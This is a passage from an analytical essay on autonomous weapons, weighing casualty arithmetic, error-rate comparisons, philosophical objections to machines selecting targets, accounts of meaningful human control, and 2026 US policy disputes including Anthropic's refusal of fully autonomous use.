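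Bogosian asks how much more frequent wars would have to become before automation increased total deaths. If civilians account for half of war deaths, and automation saves all the soldiers on both sides, the number of wars would have to more than double. If civilians make up a fraction *c* of the dead, the break-even point is 1/*c* times as many wars. But when only one side automates, the enemy's soldiers still die. The last row of the table uses his Iraq War figures of 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths.

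| What automation does | Share of deaths it prevents in each war | Increase in wars that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Saves all soldiers, and half the dead are civilians | 50% | 100% |
| Saves all soldiers, and three-quarters of the dead are civilians | 25% | 33% |
| Saves only coalition soldiers, in wars like Iraq | 3.4% | about 4% |

So Bogosian's reassuring result depends on both sides automating. In a war like the one in Iraq, a very small increase in the willingness to fight would cancel the gain. If we count only civilian deaths, any increase in that willingness would make the outcome worse unless the machines also make fewer mistakes.

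Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that body armour also makes war safer for soldiers, and nobody wants to ban it. Bogosian adds that some military interventions protect people, so more willingness to fight isn't always bad. Riesen points out that the extent to which safer wars encourage governments to fight is an empirical question, and he puts the burden of proof on critics who think autonomous weapons are different. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but someone who claims that autonomous weapons will save lives overall also needs an estimate of how much they would encourage governments to fight.

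### Error rates from different settings

Armies have good reasons to give machines the easier tasks first, which can make the machines look better than they are. In this invented example, soldiers and machines each carry out 1,000 engagements:

| | Mistaken attacks in open country | Mistaken attacks in towns | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 9.1% |
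| Machines | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 3.8% |

The machines are twice as likely as soldiers to make a mistake in each setting, although they seem less than half as likely overall. An army that relied on the overall rates and replaced its soldiers in towns with machines would double the number of mistaken attacks there.

The long record of weapons like Phalanx is therefore weak evidence about newer ones. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent change is the use of modern AI in a much wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded systems were used for. Horowitz distinguishes munitions, which a person launches with a fairly specific purpose, from platforms, such as a drone that patrols in search of insurgents. He expects the risk to grow as a machine has to do more of the work of telling people apart.

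Bogosian offers a reason to expect machines to manage this. He argues that an army will not buy a weapon that attacks its own troops, and that a machine that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones can also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. But many insurgents wear civilian clothes. An army can also give its own soldiers transponders, which would protect them without helping the weapon recognise civilians.

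Data about soldiers are also hard to generalize. A survey from Iraq in 2006 doesn't show how troops with good training and better sensors would behave in another war.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of machines and soldiers would measure how often each attacks the wrong people when both have the same sensors and do the same task in similar places. Investigators independent of the army would have to establish who the dead were. The data would also have to include occasions when each held fire, and how often the army attacked before and after it had the machines. Reliably distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate would take more than 2,000 engagements each for machines and soldiers.

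An army could learn much about how soldiers and software compare without killing anyone. It could test soldiers, the software, and soldiers using the software on recordings of past operations in which investigators have since identified the people involved. The test would set realistic time limits and include some recordings of people surrendering. It would leave out most of the fear and exhaustion that Arkin thinks make soldiers dangerous, so it would probably make soldiers look better than they are in battle. The army would therefore have to check the results against records from the field.

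No army appears to have published such a comparison by late 2026, and little is known about the autonomous attacks that have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to reach the target and exploded nearby.

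Three of these five known deaths were of civilians, but we can't infer an error rate of 60% because we don't know how many similar drones the two sides have launched or who else those drones have killed. The operators in Zaporizhzhia had also chosen a petrol station as the destination, so the software was not the only possible cause of those deaths.

Militaries may not even have records of which strikes used AI. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the US Department of War, asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without such records, nobody can compare civilian deaths in strikes that used AI with deaths in those that did not. A commander who justifies sending an autonomous weapon into a town by saying that soldiers would have killed more civilians is therefore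 guessing.

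## Whether a reliable machine may select who is killed

Suppose an autonomous weapon never caused a wrongful death and nobody could hijack it. Many people would still not want it to choose which enemy soldiers die. They often say that such a death offends human dignity, because a machine can't recognise the humanity of the person it kills. The standard reply is that a cruise missile or a shell can't recognise that person's humanity either.

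To test that reply, imagine the same death happening in four ways. An enemy mortarman is eating breakfast beside his mortar.

- A sniper watches him through a scope for ten minutes, then shoots him.
- An observer reports a mortar crew at a certain map square, and an artillery officer orders a shell fired at it.
- He walks down the path for water and steps on a mine that a soldier laid last week.
- An autonomous weapon, which an officer launched an hour ago against mortar crews in the valley, recognises him as one of them and fires.

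Suppose either an autonomous weapon or an artillery shell could kill the same soldier. In each case he is a legitimate target, he dies at once, and the attack harms nobody else. If an objection to the autonomous weapon applies equally to the shell, it would also rule out most artillery, and few critics want that.

### Whether such a machine is possible

The philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, writing with Strawser in 2015, doubted that any machine could exercise moral judgement. According to the blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), they reasoned that programmers could give a machine moral judgement only by writing it as a list of rules, and that nobody can do this. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that any moral code, however carefully drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically.

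The blogger is unconvinced, because a program that learns from examples doesn't need its makers to state the rules, and because engineers might one day simulate a human brain. He also thinks it unwise to say what artificial intelligence can never do, since such claims tend to be disproved.

However, the supposition doesn't require a machine that judges. Purves and his co-authors themselves distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun; weighing the facts wrongly in moral terms; and carrying out a sound decision badly, such as firing too late. In a limited setting, a machine could avoid all three without understanding anything, as a thermometer gives the right temperature without understanding heat. If McDowell is right, no machine will avoid them in every setting, but one might in a valley where the only people are mortar crews.

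### Asaro's requirement of human judgement

Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, bases his case on the right to life and on the law of war:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether the rules permit killing him in this situation.
2. Only a human being can consider this, because the rules need interpretation and someone has to answer for how he interprets them.
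3. An autonomous weapon kills people whose cases no human being has considered.
4. So it kills arbitrarily, however accurate it is.

To support the second premise, he points to the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. To count as taking part, a civilian's act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people. It must cause that harm in one causal step. The civilian must also be acting in support of one side and against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers to stop them murdering his family doesn't meet the last condition, although on video he may look just like a fighter.

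A perfect machine would apply the rules correctly even in hard cases, so the difficulty of the rules can't be the whole objection. Asaro's deeper claim is that human judgement is part of justice itself. He compares killing in war with a trial, where due process gives the accused a right to question the rules and whether they fit his case, and to appeal to someone who can understand him. Even if a machine convicted only guilty people, many of us would object to sending someone to prison when no person had considered his case. Asaro would let soldiers take advice from more accurate software, but he would not let it replace them, however good its results.

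He thinks human involvement is good enough only if the person has training, information and time to deliberate, and is accountable for the decision.

The best reply is that soldiers in battle don't get due process from anyone. Unlike an accused man, who can call witnesses, the mortarman can't make his case, because he doesn't know that the sniper is there. The law lets his enemies kill him because he belongs to an armed force, even while he is eating breakfast. The sniper has no further legal question to consider unless the mortarman has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and a perfect machine would take account of both exceptions.

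Asaro's comparison is much more convincing when an army accuses a civilian of joining the fighting. An attack on him resembles a verdict on what he did, and it seems reasonable to demand that somebody reach that verdict and be able to defend it. Asaro's first premise is therefore plausible for people who become targets through their conduct, but doubtful for soldiers in uniform.

### Killing for the right reasons

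Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which doesn't depend on whether machines make moral mistakes:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines lack.
3. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to using it.

The just war tradition has long required that a state have the right intention when it goes to war. Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to each soldier's acts during the war. To show why reasons matter, they describe a man who gives Mary flowers. He acts generously if he wants to cheer her up, but spitefully if he only wants to make her boyfriend jealous, although Mary gets the same flowers.

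The main example Purves and his co-authors give is a sociopath who joins an army defending his country. He enjoys following orders, obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason to hold back. They argue that anyone troubled by sending this man to fight should also be troubled by sending a machine. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the case at length.

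Dombrovszki replies that armies want the similarity, because they build such machines to follow directions precisely. He thinks it is plausibly enough that the commanders who give the orders have the right intention. For example, the officer in the valley wants to stop the mortars from shelling a town, and his weapon kills the mortarman because the man is helping to fire one. If the firing rule matches the officer's reason exactly, it is hard to see what is missing. The officer has no reason to kill this mortarman rather than another, but the same is true of the artillery officer.

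Our unease about the sociopath may also come from the risk he poses. We wonder what he would do if his orders changed or nobody was watching. The example stipulates that he will behave, but readers may still react as if he might not.

Another reply is that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins accept this point in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, although two of them had made the argument it answers. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern with motives would be a reason to prefer the machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commander's reasons for deploying it, and denies that this would be a reason to prefer even ideal troops to the machine.

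Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that their objection might be outweighed if machines were much better than soldiers in other ways. Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, choosing the soldier means 15 more attacks on the wrong people, in return for better reasons behind the other 80. That seems a great deal of harm to accept for better reasons, and the people harmed are not the ones who care about the soldier's motives.

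The three also argue that their objection doesn't rule out driverless cars, which might have to choose whom to hit in a crash. They point out that engineers don't design cars to kill and that cars would rarely face such a choice. Dombrovszki answers that combatants are legitimate targets, so a count of the weapon's lethal decisions should include only its accidental killings of civilians. But the dispute is about whether a machine may decide to kill even a legitimate target, and leaving combatants' deaths out of the count assumes that it may.

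### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held in 1972 that whatever we do to a person intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". On this view, even in war an attacker has to relate to his enemy as one person to another. He does so by attacking the enemy because of something that makes him a legitimate target, and by acknowledging that he would otherwise have no right to attack. A machine can't relate to anyone in this way. Sparrow argues that if a machine decides on the attack, no person has decided whether the target should live or die, and that this treats the target with profound disrespect.

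Sparrow himself raises the best objection to this. Unless the weapon is a moral agent, we can see it as a tool the officer uses to kill, and the relation holds between the officer and the people he means to kill. He needn't know who they are. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is there. People who lay mines don't know who their victims will be, and that may not even be determined yet. If these attackers can respect their enemies, so can the officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

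Sparrow therefore bases his argument on social convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on how a society understands it. Sparrow cites surveys that found widespread hostility to machines that are allowed to kill. He concludes that sending such a machine now expresses disrespect, whatever the officer privately thinks of the enemy, and that this is enough to justify working for a ban. He admits that the case is weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

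In *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), a reply to two critics, Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He rejects the usual explanation of why they are evil, which is that they can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. An army can keep civilians out of a minefield around a base, for example, by fencing and marking it. If mines are evil even there, the reason must be something other than the danger to civilians.

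Skerker and his co-authors find this unconvincing. Poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, so an army that uses them attacks its enemies as human beings as well as soldiers. A bullet from an autonomous weapon hurts no more than one from a rifle. They also note that an army could show enemy soldiers respect by using autonomous weapons, if this gave them a better assurance that nobody will kill them after they surrender.

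Sparrow's appeal to convention has a further problem if the machine never errs. The survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggests that the public's revulsion is largely a fear of errors. If so, it would probably fade as people got used to a perfect machine, which would weaken his objection. Revulsion can also be mistaken, since people have found many harmless things disgusting. A shared reaction therefore needs a supporting reason to justify giving up a weapon that would save lives.

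### What soldiers give up, and to whom

Skerker and colleagues look for such a reason in what makes killing between soldiers permissible at all. They accept the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill each other if they follow the rules. Their argument goes like this:

1. Enemy soldiers don't wrong a soldier by killing him in battle, because he has given up to them his claim not to be attacked.
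2. A person can give up such a claim only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding the value of human life.
3. A machine doesn't understand it.
4. So a soldier has given up nothing to the machine.
5. An officer can't transfer his own permission to the machine.
6. So if he has a machine select and kill an enemy soldier, he wrongs that soldier.

Skerker and his co-authors explain the first premise by comparing soldiers with people who live under a decent police force. We all have a duty to support institutions that protect other people's rights, so an officer who follows the rules can arrest a suspect without wronging him. They think a volunteer who enlists likewise takes on a role in which his enemies may attack him, just as he may attack them. The premise doesn't require him to sign anything. He hasn't given up his right to life altogether, because then anybody would be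 permitted to kill him.

To defend the third premise, they say that a person learns what life is worth from having a life of his own. He knows that he will die, cares about plans he has chosen, and can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. Software can log everything it does without fearing death or enjoying life. They argue that an enemy would also wrong soldiers by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic killers against them. A missile officer on a submarine is different because he can think about the seriousness of what he does, even if he never sees the people he kills.

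The fifth premise rests on comparisons with civilian life. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but this doesn't permit him to send them to another firm. An executive can't let his seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation.

These examples support the argument less than they seem to. People at the other firm would read the client's records. If the accountant instead ran the records through tax software on his own computer, few clients would complain that they had never given up their privacy to the software. Whether the comparison applies to the weapon depends on whether the weapon is more like the other firm or more like the software.

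Skerker and his co-authors consider a version of Robillard's dilemma, in which a weapon is either only a tool or an agent to which soldiers could give up their claims. They grant that simple weapons are tools, but answer that a sophisticated one might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than soldiers do without becoming an agent. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that such a machine is more than a tool. A better sensor also reduces mistakes, and nobody thinks that an officer who uses one has handed the killing to somebody else.

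Their answer also has the odd implication that an army could meet the objection by making its weapon less discriminating. A crude weapon that fires at any warm shape would count as a tool, so the objection would not apply to it, but it might apply to a weapon that could detect whether the mortarman was surrendering.

Skerker and his co-authors' account of why soldiers give up their claims raises another doubt. They think that both sides accept the rules partly because the rules let them do their duty while limiting suffering. On those grounds, soldiers on both sides would seem to have good reason to accept the use of a machine that never attacks a man who has surrendered. A similar argument has been made about villagers in Pakistan, who were said to prefer drone strikes to more destructive operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that people who have to choose between two threats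 haven't freely consented to either. That is a fair point about the villagers, but on Skerker's account a soldier who volunteers has already accepted that somebody may attack him.

The account is harder to apply to conscripts, because they didn't choose the role, and Skerker and his co-authors leave out the more complex argument about them. They offer their account mainly to explain why people feel horror at these weapons, and say it could do so even if the moral equality of combatants were false. One of the three adds that he doesn't find being killed by a robot any worse than being killed by a terrorist.

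### Killing as a system

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons make killing systematic. They object to this practice as a whole rather than to any single death. An army that uses these weapons against people must first represent those people as data, such as a shape, a heat signature or a pattern of movement. The system then targets everyone who matches, using the same procedure each time. Renic and Schwarz think this leads the army to value its enemies' lives less and weakens the moral agency of the people who do the killing.

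They draw on the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared in the early nuclear age that people could be used "like screws in a machine", contributing to acts they would reject if they could imagine the effects. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, had a similar worry about organisations that use people as parts. His worry also applies to Robillard's imaginary army, in which soldiers carry out the steps of a program by hand, so the objection isn't specific to computers.

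One reply is that armies have always sorted people by crude data, such as uniforms. An artillery staff planning fire on a hundred map squares doesn't consider each man in them individually. And if the machine is perfect, a low opinion of the enemy can't lead it to attack the wrong people.

A weapon that attacks only legitimate targets might still attack a great many of them. People would still decide whether to go to war, where to launch the weapons and when to stop. An army with perfect weapons could wipe out a beaten force of conscripts during its retreat without breaking the rule of distinction, and nobody on its own side would have to watch. Soldiers who had to do the same killing themselves might grow sick of it and ask their commanders to offer terms. Whether delegation would really make people more callous is an empirical question. Experiments in which people cheated more when they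 delegated to a machine offer some evidence that it would, but those experiments were about money.

Heller objects that critics like Renic and Schwarz compare the machine with a soldier who hardly exists, one who sees accurately, reasons calmly, isn't moved by fear or hatred, and does what he judges to be right. Heller reads psychological research as showing that bias, negative emotion and physical exhaustion badly distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He expects that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

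Renic and Schwarz answer that their objection doesn't depend on soldiers being ideal. They argue that even if soldiers often fail, it matters that a machine can't understand human situations, has no experiences to draw on, and has no idea what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is. They add that people designed the laws of war with human abilities and limitations in mind.

Heller is right that a soldier's capacity for judgement doesn't guarantee good results. Renic and Schwarz correctly point out that a flawed soldier still has a capacity the machine lacks, but they need to explain why this should matter to the man who dies, particularly if the soldier never uses it. So do Skerker and colleagues, who hold that the capacity to act for moral reasons matters even when a soldier doesn't exercise it.

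George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War suggests an answer. Orwell had gone out to snipe at the enemy near Huesca when a half-dressed man jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the sight of the trousers made the man look to him like a fellow creature and no longer like a Fascist. Walzer accepts that shooting him would have been permissible.

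A perfect machine with orders to attack enemy soldiers would have killed the man Orwell spared, because he was a legitimate target. Its programmers could add exceptions, but they would probably not have thought to add one for a soldier holding up his trousers. So even a machine that kills only legitimate targets will kill people whom a soldier would have spared. That is a real loss, but it doesn't wrong the man, because he had no right to Orwell's mercy.

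MacIntosh, who thinks that moral control matters more than human control, could accept this example. If sparing the man was the better choice, a machine that can't spare him doesn't yet have perfect moral control, and a person should decide, but only because the person chooses better. If a soldier showed mercy to one man in a thousand and wrongly killed three, MacIntosh would send the machine. Critics who still preferred the soldier would have to explain to the families of those three people what was gained by sending him.

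### The four deaths compared

The table shows what each argument implies about the mortarman's death. Sparrow's argument has two rows because he gives two accounts of respect.

| Requirement | Sniper | Shell | Mine | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has considered this case | Met | Met, because an observer saw the crew | Not met | Not met |
| Whoever decides to kill has the right reasons | Depends on his motives | Depends on the officer's motives | Depends on the motives of whoever laid it | Not met, if the machine decides |
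| The attacker relates to his enemy as a person | Can be met | Can be met | Can be met | Can be met, if the machine is a tool |
| The means doesn't express contempt by convention | Met | Met | Doubtful | Not met, as long as people feel this way |
| The mortarman has given up his claim to whoever targets him | Met | Met | Met, if the mine is a tool | Not met, if the machine is sophisticated |
| The killing isn't part of an impersonal system | Usually met | Depends on the scale | Depends on the scale | Not met, if the army uses it widely |

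Asaro's requirement distinguishes the autonomous weapon from this shell only because an observer looked at the target. If a staff had planned the barrage the night before and nobody had looked at the map square since, no one would have considered the mortarman's case. Asaro would have to object to that shell too, and armies fire many like it. His argument separates attacks in which someone looks at the target from attacks in which nobody does, and armies use shells in both.

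The arguments about right reasons and about giving up claims do rule out the autonomous weapon while allowing even the unobserved shell. Both depend on treating the machine's selection as a decision, or an act of targeting, that isn't the officer's. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply this to landmines. They accept that a mine able to spare civilians would face an objection that ordinary mines don't, because it chooses whom to kill. They add that it could still be an improvement overall, since ordinary mines kill indiscriminately.

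In the matched cases, though, both mines would kill the mortarman, and it is hard to see what extra complaint he has against the clever one. That mine would have spared a shepherd, or the mortarman himself if he had been surrendering. The same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapon and the unobserved shell. Unlike the shell, the weapon can select its targets, but if it never errs, selecting only means that it spares people the shell might have killed.

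Sparrow's appeal to convention can also distinguish the autonomous weapon from artillery, because people are used to artillery. That explains why the autonomous weapon seems worse, but familiarity alone is a poor reason to think it is worse.

None of the arguments gives a convincing reason to prefer an unobserved shell to a perfect autonomous weapon. But the sniper watched the mortarman for ten minutes and could have put down his rifle for a reason nobody had thought of beforehand. Replacing him with a machine removes that possibility, which does not exist with an unobserved shell. The objection to a reliable machine therefore depends on what the army would otherwise use.

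### What each argument would forbid

Asaro wants a treaty banning any automated system that takes lives without an informed human decision in each use of force. The ban would cover weapons that attack tanks or radars, as well as those that attack individual soldiers, because people are in or near tanks and radars. His principle does not rule out a ship's gun shooting down a missile with nobody aboard, though his definition of an autonomous weapon includes some of these guns.

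Sparrow also supports a treaty against developing and deploying autonomous weapons. He doesn't count Phalanx as one, because his definition requires some uncertainty about what a weapon will attack even when it works perfectly. But his argument applies to a machine that hunts submarines, although he thinks such a machine might distinguish its targets very reliably.

The right-reasons argument counts against every weapon that makes life-and-death decisions, but a large enough saving in lives could outweigh it. Skerker and colleagues would find a wrong only where a sophisticated machine targets people, and they take no position on whether avoiding that wrong matters more than the lives the machine might save. Renic and Schwarz's argument applies most strongly to using the weapons on people routinely and in large numbers, and only weakly to a gun that defends one ship for a few minutes. MacIntosh's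 view would not forbid any type of weapon in itself.

These arguments give little support to a compromise that bans weapons aimed at people but allows those aimed at vehicles. A weapon that detects only a tank can kill the crew without detecting them. If dignity requires an attacker to recognise the people he kills, the crew has at least as strong a complaint as the mortarman. A better reason for excepting vehicles is that software makes fewer mistakes about tanks than about human fighters, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine that makes no mistakes.

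## What human control a justified launch would need

Real weapons can attack illegitimate targets by mistake, so a launch is a decision about the deaths that follow only if the person launching has enough control. That person needs to know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and have enough power over its use, for the results to count as their own doing.

Having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee adequate human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that this person may control one part of a chain of events but not the part that matters morally, or may misunderstand what the system can do. The ICRC likewise wants a close connection between what the person activating a weapon intends and what happens in the specific attack. It does not accept that human control is sufficient just because people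 developed, deployed and activated the weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process leading to it would respond to strong reasons to act differently, and if he has taken responsibility for that process as his own. An agoraphobic may know that he should go out to help someone in the street, but his phobia doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which its users act, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

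They call one condition *tracking*. The weapon and its crew must together respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. A system that checks for children near a target has to meet two requirements:

- If children were there, it would register them.
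- If no children were there, it would not register any.

The weapon must also hold fire when it registers children, if its commander would want it to.

One of their examples, software that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, fails such a test because it would label a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that has destroyed 200 tanks in an empty desert without harming a civilian may also fail, because it has never operated near civilians.

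Tracking does not require anyone to steer. Devitt imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the course the archer set. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it does what the archer intended.

The other condition, *tracing*, requires that what the weapon does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used it, and who understood what it could do and that others might hold him to account. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash, for example, traces back to his decision to drink. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check, or have others check, before take-off that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he couldn't have discovered a fault, the responsibility may trace back to the designers.

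Tracing identifies who must answer for a death, but people can be answerable for questions they did not settle themselves, as a referee is when he tosses a coin. Tracking is closer to what the launch argument requires. If a weapon attacks only when the officer, knowing the facts, would want it to, his general decision covers each death even though he never saw the target.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the weapon to track the officer's reasons. It could track those of its designers or of legislators, and so be under human control even if the officer didn't control it. They also accept that a weapon under human control can serve an evil purpose, so control is necessary but not sufficient for a justified launch.

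No weapon will respond to every reason a person might have not to shoot. Orwell, for example, decided against shooting a man because the man was holding up his trousers. But an officer can choose launches in which few such reasons are likely to arise.

### Limits on a launch

*Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level requirements that engineers still need to turn into properties of actual systems. Officers also have to apply them to actual missions. The ICRC suggests constraints on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, duration and movement, along with requirements for reliability, supervision and deactivation. The table lists six limits of this kind and the earlier objections they address.

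| Limit | What the officer needs | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | A description that nearly settles whether something is a legitimate target | The software applies a rule about sensor readings, not a judgement about legitimacy |
| Area | A boundary the weapon can't cross, around a place he knows about | The launch leaves open who will die, and a hijacker could send the weapon elsewhere |
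| Duration | An end time that comes before his information is out of date | Knowledge ages after the launch |
| Surroundings | Good grounds to expect few civilians, and few things that resemble targets | Even accurate software selects many civilians where fighters are rare |
| Testing | Error rates for this software in similar conditions, and results from teams that tried to deceive or hijack it | He can't weigh a risk that he can't estimate |
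| Power to abort | A secure way to stop the weapon, and someone who would notice a reason to stop it | Nobody can revise the decision after launch |

Some of these limits can be looser if others are tighter. Suppose again that civilians enter each square mile 0.1 times an hour on average, and that the commander wants to be 95% confident that nobody has entered since he last checked. The area in square miles multiplied by the time in hours can then be at most about 0.5. He could launch a weapon over one square mile for half an hour, or over ten square miles for three minutes. If a surveillance aircraft lets him check the whole area every ten minutes, and he can stop the weapon when he sees someone, he could cover about three square miles for as long as he keeps checking.

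Limits on time and area can't fix other failings. If the software can't tell a rake from a rifle, it may attack a farmer in the first minute, however small the area. And none of the limits would meet Asaro's requirement that a person consider each killing.

The limits also make the weapons less useful. A weapon that an army can trust over only one square mile will be little help in finding missile launchers hidden across sixty. But the army can still let the weapon search the whole area and have a person approve each attack.

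### Deciding beforehand

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast for people to follow or too slowly for people to stay attentive. She models it on the advance care directive, a document in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

Commanders would prepare by working with the system in development, exercises and trials, until they knew who would be accountable and were confident that the system could identify legitimate targets. Simulations would let them watch it at a human pace. Engineers would slow the simulation down for a defence that reacts in a fraction of a second, so that officers could work through each decision, and speed it up for a long undersea patrol in which almost nothing happens. The directive would then set out what the system may do. After an incident,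 investigators could compare what it did with what the commanders had authorised.

Suppose officers write a directive for a weapon that defends a harbour, allowing it to attack any boat that approaches a warship at more than 30 knots. In a slowed-down simulation, they notice that the directive would also allow an attack on a lifeboat answering a distress call. Without the simulation, they might have discovered this only after the weapon killed a lifeboat crew. They can now add an exception or limit the weapon to warning the officers.

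The medical comparison has limits. A patient accepts risks to herself, but a commander's directive puts at risk other people who haven't agreed to it. A doctor reading a patient's directive can also consider whether she meant it to cover something she hadn't foreseen, whereas a weapon applies its instructions. An advance control directive therefore makes a general decision better informed, but it doesn't add a decision about the particular case. Devitt doesn't claim to have settled what such a directive must contain legally or ethically, or whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one to work.

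### Approval in seconds

Elke Schwarz doubts that people can keep real control over weapons that use AI. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she thinks the user becomes part of a larger system that shapes what they know, how they reason and how long they have to think. She rejects the view that such a weapon is a neutral tool that acts only on its user's instructions.

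Her doubt extends to systems in which a person approves every attack. One of her examples is ATLAS, which the US Army designed to help ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can manually. Its software lists "objects of interest", and a soldier chooses among them. Other systems suggest a target within seconds, and the operator can accept it "with the click of a mouse". The operator formally makes the decision, but the software has already narrowed the options and set the pace.

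If software suggests a target every 20 seconds, an operator who keeps up will handle 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one operator can do only 48, so the army would need to employ 30 operators or have the software suggest fewer targets. Otherwise, the operators can't check the targets properly, even though a person approves each one.

Schwarz's doubt is therefore a strong objection to hurried approval, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, since an officer can spend a whole morning planning a launch. Schwarz could reply that the officer still depends on information from software and its makers, including in the simulations that Devitt recommends. That is a good reason to have people who didn't build the weapon design some of the tests.

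### American policy and Anthropic's refusal

Pentagon policy requires reviewers to check that an autonomous weapon's design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, which makes sense because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone that attacks people. But the phrase doesn't specify a minimum, so officials who disagree about almost every launch could all claim to follow the policy.

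It is unclear how much the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI changed this. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement. But in June, the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described the requirement as still in force, and added that a new presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The January memo did make rapid AI adoption a priority, with the aim of American "Military AI Dominance".

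According to the same Bloomberg report, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. This helps with what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, since it names someone who must answer for an attack, but it does much less to ensure what they call tracking.

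Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could answer the worry about reliability, but whether they would also remove the need for a human decision depends on why the company thinks one is necessary.

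The Pentagon insisted that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their products. On 27 February 2026 it rejected Anthropic's conditions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Human Rights Watch, he then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, a competitor that accepted the requirement.

A reasonable case for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how a country fights. But a supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, especially when failures would kill people who had no say in the contract. Requiring that use be "lawful" is also a weak safeguard while states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons.

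### Treaty proposals and the Geneva conference

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the need for tracking, since an officer can't know that a weapon will respond to his reasons if he can't predict what it will do. The ban on targeting people is broader, and would forbid even a weapon that attacked only uniformed soldiers on a front line that civilians had left, where the risk of mistakes might be low. A defender of the ban can answer that front lines move, soldiers surrender, and armies would stretch any exception. This seems a better argument for the ban than the claim that killing people by machine always disrespects them.

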